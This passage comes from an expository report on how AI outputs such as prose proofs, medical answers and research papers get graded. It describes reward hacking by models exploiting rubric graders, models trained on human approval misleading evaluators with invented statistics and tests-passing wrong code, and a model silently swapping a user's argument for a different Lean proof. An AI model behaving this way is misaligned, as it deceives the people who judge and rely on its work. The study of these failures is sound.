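Papers from 2026 still use human graders for the same reason. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a cheap method for solving competition problems, used an automatic grader whose ratings correlate with human ones at 0.93 but can be less accurate on AI-written text. Olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians therefore graded one full run for each of two models without seeing the automatic scores, and their grades were consistent with those scores. The paper suggests treating any gap between the two kinds of grade as a possible sign that the solver has learned to exploit the grader. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) returns to the 2025 USA olympiad and shows how much work reliable human grading takes. Two experts each graded 48 solutions separately, justified every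 mark in writing, and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one grade per solution.

Experts start to disagree when they grade answers to research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several mathematicians grade the same answers to 43 questions and compared the grades in 144 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, they agreed exactly in 56.2% of the pairs and to within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. One cause was that graders sometimes marked a solution wrong because it cited a theorem they had never heard of, even though the theorem existed and applied. Mathematicians could in principle have resolved such cases by looking up the theorem, so these were errors in checking, and whether the solution was correct still had a definite answer.

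### DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained grader as the source of reward

No existing program can check proofs written in prose, so training on them can't use program-checked rewards. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a trained grader instead. Shao and colleagues built the model in five stages.

1. Human marks. The team collected about 17,500 proof problems from competitions and had a model write solutions. Experts scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
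2. A grader. The team trained a model to read a proof, list its flaws and then give a score. The closer the score came to the expert's, the larger the reward.
3. A check on the criticisms. A grader trained this way can earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So experts also rated the grader's criticisms, and the team trained another model to judge whether the flaws on the list exist and justify the score. From then on, the grader earned full reward only if its criticisms also passed this check. On proofs held back for testing, the quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
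4. A prover. The team trained a model to write proofs, with the grader's score as the main part of its reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof.
5. New marks without experts. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team ran the grader many times on each new proof and kept a criticism only if most of the follow-up checks upheld it. If no criticism survived, the proof counted as correct and became a training example for the grader. In the last two rounds this process replaced the human experts entirely.

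The self-assessment in stage 4 discourages the prover from passing off a bad proof as correct. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. If the prover writes a worthless proof and gives it a perfect score, the reward is 0. If it rates the same proof as a failure and describes the flaws accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the prover still does best by solving the problem.

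On hard problems, the finished system drafts many proofs, grades each one repeatedly and revises the most promising. DeepSeek reports that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously difficult undergraduate contest.

The last stage could go wrong if the grader and the model that checks it miss the same kind of error. A flawed proof would then become a positive example, the grader would learn to accept more like it, and the prover would earn rewards for writing them. Repeated grading by the same model would not expose such a systematic error, which is the kind that Egashira and colleagues planted in their arithmetic grader. The competition results are evidence that this didn't go badly wrong, because the problems were outside the training loop. But the results cover only proofs of a few pages,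 on problems that a school or university student could solve in an afternoon.

### Gold medals in 2025

DeepSeek's result followed two better-known ones. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in prose and kept to the contestants' time limits. The olympiad's markers graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its answers. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof had reached the silver standard with proofs written in Lean.

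OpenAI presented the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify. In a thread reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog, the company contrasted olympiad proofs, which are pages long and take experts hours to grade, with a qualifying contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It credited new general-purpose techniques but didn't explain them. Google disclosed slightly more. In an account quoted in the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google said it trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to past problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions.

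OpenAI's model offered no solution to the sixth problem. In an interview with Scientific American, members of the team discussed why this was a step forward. Four months earlier, the models in *Proof or Bluff?* had usually presented their failed attempts as finished proofs. A system that leaves a problem blank when it can't solve it raises the share of correct proofs among those it submits, which helps both human and machine readers.

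These results are the best argument that people and models can check prose well enough without a formal language. Skilled markers graded the solutions against an established scheme, several systems independently reached the same standard, and at least one did so by training against a grader of prose. But olympiad markers have help that nobody can give them for an open problem. The setters already have a short solution to each problem and have spent months deciding which partial arguments deserve points.

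In February 2026, a group of research mathematicians issued the First Proof challenge. They published ten problems from their own work, kept the solutions private, and invited anyone with an AI system to try them. OpenAI attempted all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct. It no longer stood by one proof it had been confident in, and several others were still under review, even though the experts had a known proof of each problem for comparison.

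### Navier–Stokes: a proof with a Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had found such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out while a smooth external force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that work on their own and exchange messages, reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean and verify it.

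The prose version is 166 pages long, and human readers were much slower. "I don't think anyone has completely verified the proof yet," the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News for *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been hard to extract any human understanding from the text, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could teach the field much.

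So mathematicians believed a proof that none of them had finished reading, largely because of the Lean version. That is a reasonable basis for believing the theorem, provided that people have checked the formal statement, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI said it would not claim the money.

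#### Two proofs that don't match

It is tempting to go one step further and treat the Lean check as a check of the 166 pages. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why that doesn't follow. They start with a theorem that a school student can test: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it, which factors the polynomial as

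(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and claims that both factors are non-negative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The kernel accepted the result, and rightly, but its approval meant nothing for the argument the user had supplied.

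They then found mismatches in OpenAI's work. One concerns an estimate in the prose paper's Lemma 8.6, which limits how large the solution of a certain equation can be, given the size of the input function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The difference comes from the way each argument adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers k. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, wave k shrinks at least as fast as (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation costs one power and taking m derivatives costs m more:

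- prose paper: −(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3
- Lean version: −(m + 5) + 1 + m = −4

In two dimensions the series has a finite sum whenever the power is below −2, so either version gives a bound. But the Lean theorem assumes more about F and therefore doesn't prove the estimate printed in the paper. Another mismatch, in a bound on the fluid's pressure, is more fundamental. The two bounds involve different quantities, neither obviously follows from the other, and the Lean argument proves its version differently.

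Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code leaves open whether particular lemmas in OpenAI's paper are true as written. They do not claim that the prose is wrong. The weaker estimate need not do any harm, since F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and a person formalizing the lemma might also have settled for five because the details were easier. But anyone who builds on the paper's estimate with m + 4 is relying on prose that someone still has to check.

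OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the problem. If OpenAI and Hansen are both right, there is a formal proof that almost nobody can read and a prose proof that nobody has fully checked. Mathematicians hoped to learn new techniques from the prose proof, so it matters whether that proof is correct even if the Lean code establishes the theorem.

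### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, the month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

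About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. A company representative said about 50% of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may measure different things, since the first refers to main results and the second to results in general. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, warned that some of the unformalized ones could contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

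OpenAI made its first correction on 7 October, a day after the release, when it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. The 500-step calculation leaves out this kind of clustering, where one mistake affects several papers. A formalization that followed the original argument would have failed at the wrong sign, but one that was free to depart from it might have corrected the sign without flagging the change, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial, and left the error in the manuscript.

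OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts at the same time. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected false statements, others clarified assumptions, and one fixed an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti credits OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The seventeen affected manuscripts, about 2% of the total, are only those in which someone had found something to fix by the second day, so they don't indicate how many errors remain.

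Outside review has gone slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Judging relevance doesn't check the proofs, so most of that work remained even for these 30. Buzzard expects the community to take a long time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had passed Lean.

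Some of the papers are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list, tried to read the solution and decided that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. She also asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results and got the answer that the work was "a serious hallucination". Model graders have been unreliable, so this answer is weak evidence against the result, but it shows that a reader can't settle the matter by asking another model. The quality of the papers also varies. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read did a better job of citing other people's work.

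Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, as Infobae reports, that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This would help with checking as well as openness, particularly if OpenAI included proofs it had examined and rejected. Readers could then estimate how often the model's confident proofs are right before any filtering, which is the starting figure for the false-acceptance calculation.

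If a specialist needed one week for each of the roughly 216 unformalized results, the whole set would take one person more than four years of work, whereas the model needed about three hours for each. Spreading the work over many specialists would shorten the wait, but it would take them away from other research, and for some topics only a handful of people are qualified.

OpenAI has since tried holding a proof back. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics and is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof is 1,147 pages long, almost seven times the length of the Navier–Stokes paper. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This spares other mathematicians from reading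 a proof that may be wrong, but only the committee and whoever it consults can check it for mistakes.

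## Research papers and medical answers: grading without a formal standard

Adding detail almost always settles a disagreement about a mathematical proof, but it may not settle one between doctors about a reply to a worried parent, or between reviewers about whether a paper deserves publication. Outside mathematics, a long answer can be hard to check because people disagree about what a good answer is, because it depends on facts about the world or the future that the grader can't observe, or because there is too much to read.

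| | Research paper | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed criterion | Reviewers differ over what is new or important | Doctors differ over how much to explain and how cautious to be |
| Facts out of sight | Whether the result holds on other data, and whether anyone will build on it | What is actually wrong with the patient, and what happens if they follow the advice |
| Too much to read | Text, code, data and records of hundreds of experiments | Usually not a problem, since most answers are short |

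Some parts of research papers and medical answers are verifiable. Anyone can rerun a paper's code or look up the correct dose of a drug. But a reproducible paper can still be pointless, and a medical answer can leave out the most important fact even if everything in it is true.

In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS measured how much its reviewers disagree by having two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and that a second review would have rejected about half of those accepted. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they agree on only 125 of them, each accepts 125 that the other rejects, which makes 250 disagreements, a quarter of the total. Reviewers disagree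 partly because their standards differ and partly because they miss things. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

### HealthBench: a medical answer as a list of criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces one large judgement about a medical answer with many small ones. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own rubric. The physicians' criteria have positive weights for things a good answer does and negative weights for things it should avoid. A language model reads the answer and decides, for each criterion, whether it applies. The score is

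(sum of the weights of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive weights)

One of the conversations is a single message, "My baby has a fever." The following made-up rubric for it shows how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care at once | +10 | met | |
| Asks how old the baby is | +7 | met | met |
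| Explains how to take the temperature | +4 | | met |
| Advises giving fluids | +3 | | met |
| Advises light clothing | +2 | | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | | |
| Score | | 17/26 = 65% | 16/26 = 62% |

Answer A might be two sentences long, and it tells the parent what to do. Answer B leaves out the only urgent advice but scores almost as well, because points from the easy criteria make up for the omission. If B also recommended aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness in children, its score would drop to 8/26, or 31%.

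HealthBench also has 34 criteria that physicians agreed on and apply across many conversations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on rubrics, used these criteria to grade a trained model's reply to the same message. Two of them applied, and one required that the advice to get medical help not be buried in a long text. The reply was about 10,900 characters long and met neither criterion, so it earned no points.

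The same study measured how closely a model grader agrees with physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether an answer met a criterion for 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, on which physicians had given 60,896 verdicts. Balanced F1, the measure of agreement, weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Perfect agreement scores 1, and tossing a coin scores at most about 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, the average physician 0.65, and GPT-4.1 0.71 by OpenAI's own measurement. On criteria about how complex a response should be, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57.

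A rubric reduces disagreement, but the physicians' score of 0.65 shows that they still often disagree when applying the same written criterion to the same answer. GPT-4.1's higher score doesn't mean it is a better judge of medicine than a physician, because a grader that always gave the most common verdict would agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with one another.

### Rubrics as Rewards

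A rubric score is a number, so it can serve as a reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, using about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For medicine, they used the following procedure.

1. GPT-4o received each question with a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
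2. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that avoiding one earned points.
3. The model in training, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
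5. The update compared each answer with the rest of its group, as in training with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall, for a total weight of 3.9. An answer that meets one essential criterion and the optional one, and avoids the pitfall, earns 2.2/3.9, or about 0.56. Training against an answer key is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the final answer matches the key. Another version of the method, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, did best overall.

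The best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a model trained on scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A smaller experiment, which used some HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the improvement came from.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
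| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows, and turning it into a rubric adds the remaining 4.2. So a model can write the criteria about as well as people can if it starts from a good answer.

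GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on the test too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller, but it is better evidence of real improvement because that test has an answer key.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Three of the same researchers later helped test for this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the team counted how often all three frontier models rejected credit that the trained model had just started to earn on a criterion.

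With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credit that was rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point.

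Better graders can remove most of these errors, but they can't add criteria missing from the rubric. The three frontier models compared answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the one trained against the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

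Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics left out. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should include, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. A model can therefore gain points by adding material and lose few for adding mistakes.

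*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but puts more of the blame on adding up the points. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' shared criteria, which played no part in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became about four times as long. To see why, the study made small edits to 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed:

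- Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending a risky and unnecessary test added 0.3.
- Deleting the key advice cost 0.9.

Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so only the first effect is clearly larger than the noise. As in the made-up fever rubric, a model can skip the hard decision and recover the points elsewhere.

The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, brought the score on the physicians' shared criteria back up from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the simple sum but adding one criterion, which required the answer to stay on the question and suit the person asking, brought it to 34.2. A more elaborate grouping combined with the extra criterion reached 43.1, still below the untrained model's 54.1. Limiting answer length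 barely helped.

The size of the loss is uncertain because models did all the grading. Scores fell from 78.0 to 69.8 under a grader related to the one that supplied the reward, much less than the 28-point fall under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The effect also depends on the subject. On general criteria such as directness and relevance, the same kind of training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The study doesn't establish why writing is different.

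Models can gain credit even more easily by claiming that their answers are correct or meet the rubric, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. In one of its runs, all eight answers in a group got full marks for 41.2% of the questions, and identical scores give the update nothing to reinforce. The study regraded suspicious answers by making the grader quote the text that earned each point, and cancelled the point if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

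Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step so that the target keeps changing. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* also has a stronger grader score the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. A growing gap between the two graders' scores suggests that the model is exploiting the weaker grader used in training.

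### People with three or ten minutes

Human graders can have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects people's judgement of its output. They used two tasks with known answers so they could tell when the graders were wrong. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

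Asking people to score every training attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes for human scores. For the reading task, they trained one grader to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments and another to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. For the programming task, a trial had shown that evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on passing the two simplest available tests.

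Thirty-five people then judged the answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The false-acceptance rates below cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | False acceptances, before → after training |
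|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard.

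The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing statistics, picked quotations that seemed to support their answers, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in this kind of training.

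The graders had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which take roughly 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried graders than careful ones. Still, Wen and colleagues point out that companies often rely on feedback from anonymous users who spend about a minute on an answer. The models were also small by today's standards. The rubric experiments from 2026 found a similar pattern with newer models, but they used models as graders, so they don't show how well people would do now.

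### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

The best-qualified graders of a research paper are people who have spent months on the same question. To get such graders, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power and web access. People who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

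The agents did all the research engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced their results. The organizers had to patch a fault in the agent software. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The reviewers found the literature searches impressive and thought the early hypotheses resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

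David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Africa thought the traits looked hand-picked, one measure might be circular, and the training data was small for no good reason. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few warning signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen also thought the paper added little to earlier research. Both reviewers found the writing dense.

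Ordinary automatic checks would have missed almost all of this. A program could have caught that both papers exceeded the nine-page limit and confirmed that the code ran and gave the reported numbers. Someone who knows the field would have to judge whether the traits were a fair sample and whether the results mattered. Inferring from a few failures that "nothing can work" is a logical error, so a proof checker could reject it, but only after someone had translated the argument into a formal language.

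Model reviewers did better than a fixed program could. The agents' own reviewer noticed the hand-picked traits and pointed out that six failed statistics didn't prove the general claim. But it listed these faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts thought were much worse than that. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

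A model reviewer's success on two bad papers doesn't show that it could supply the reward for training better researchers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. In the notation used earlier, a reviewer that rejects everything has t = 0 and f = 0, so J is zero and a model can't learn from it. Someone would have to test model reviewers on good papers too to find out whether they can recognize good work.

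Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some organizers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which they disclose as a possible bias. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when the team repeated one experiment with different agent software. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

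### Smaller judgements, checkable sources and better graders

There is also good reason to think this kind of grading will improve. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that splitting quality into separate criteria makes it practical to check in fields without an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues found support for this when they asked models to choose between an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered one. Rubrics helped models of every size, and the smallest gained the most. With separate criteria, people can also see where they disagree, which they can't tell from a single overall mark.

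Rubrics may be safer for choosing examples than for repeated training against a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained a model to imitate answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. On the physicians' shared criteria, this model reached 66.3, compared with 54.1 before training and 26.0 for the model trained with rubric rewards. The source of the answers may explain some of the gain, but a model that only imitates good examples cannot search for weaknesses in the grader.

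Citations help when an answer depends on facts from outside sources. If medical advice cites a guideline, a reader can look up the passage, and a program can at least confirm that a quotation appears there. These checks expose invented evidence, like the statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but a reader who checks only the quoted lines won't see what the model left out. A second model could search the rest of the source for passages that contradict the answer, so the reader would have only a few paragraphs to compare.

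Graders also improve as models do. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the frontier models on 82.9% of medical verdicts, and GPT-5 on 92.6%. Using the stronger of the two training graders cut the loss of overall quality in medicine by more than half. But progress will become harder to measure once graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. If a model then disagrees with a physician, the comparison alone can't show which of them is right. The patient's outcome sometimes can, but it may take months to learn, and a training round needs its reward within minutes.

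## AlphaProof: training against Lean's verdict

A training system can reward a formal proof as soon as a program has checked it, with no expert involved and very few false acceptances. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way, by searching for proofs in Lean and learning from the ones Lean accepted. In July 2024 it supplied three of the four solutions that gave the company a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first medal-level result by an AI system. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the result, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, described the method. Other systems have since overtaken AlphaProof, but later provers have used much the same training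 loop.

### The training loop

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind method that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero needs only the rules of a game and a way to tell who has won. In AlphaProof, the moves are proof steps in Lean, and a finished proof is a win.

The opening problem of the 2024 olympiad is a convenient example. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down, so ⌊2.7⌋ is 2. The answer is the even whole numbers. In an online discussion that a member of the team started, Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed that AlphaProof received a statement of roughly this form:

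```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The part in curly brackets is the set of real numbers with the property. The sign `∀` means "for every", `∣` means "divides", and `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the whole numbers from 1 to n. The blank `_` is where the answer goes.

The main training took place before the contest, on other problems. It repeated four steps:

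1. Translation. A version of Google's Gemini model, which the team had trained for this job, translated about a million prose problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the total as 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each prose problem.
2. Search. The model suggests proof steps, and Lean carries them out. A step either fails or leaves a new list of things to prove, from which the search continues. The system looks for a disproof as well as a proof.
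3. Verdict. Lean checks any finished proof or disproof, and only the ones it accepts count.
4. Update. Training on an accepted proof makes the model more likely to suggest the steps that worked. The improved model can then solve harder problems.

Mathlib contained 161,483 theorems in late 2024, according to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024). AlphaProof's practice set had about 500 times as many problems. These came without formal proofs, but the training loop needs only statements, because the model finds the proofs itself.

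AlphaProof can also learn from false statements because it looks for disproofs as well as proofs. Suppose a translation of the α problem gives the answer as all whole numbers. This is false because α = 1 and n = 2 give the sum 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof can prove that the statement is false and train on the disproof, while a system that looked only for proofs could search forever and learn nothing.

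*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is usually pass or fail on the completed proof. For example, the open prover described in *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) writes 32 complete proofs of each theorem, and a proof gets the reward for success only if Lean accepts all of it. If one of the 32 passes, the comparison step described earlier gives it a value of about +5.57 and each of the others about −0.18. AlphaProof's search wastes less work because Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so the search can drop it without finishing the proof.

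### Wrong translations in training and in tests

Models make mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean. Suppose the translator wrote "for some n" instead of "for every n" in the α problem. Every real number would then have the property, since n = 1 always works. If the translator also filled in the original problem's answer, the formal statement would imply that every real number is an even whole number. AlphaProof could quickly disprove this using 1 as a counterexample.

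This is still a usable training example, because Lean's verdict is correct for the statement it received and the steps of the disproof are valid. The model has practised on an easier problem than the one in the source, but it hasn't learned anything false. By contrast, if a model is trained against an answer key and someone miscopies a question but keeps the original key, the program rewards an answer that is wrong for the question the model saw.

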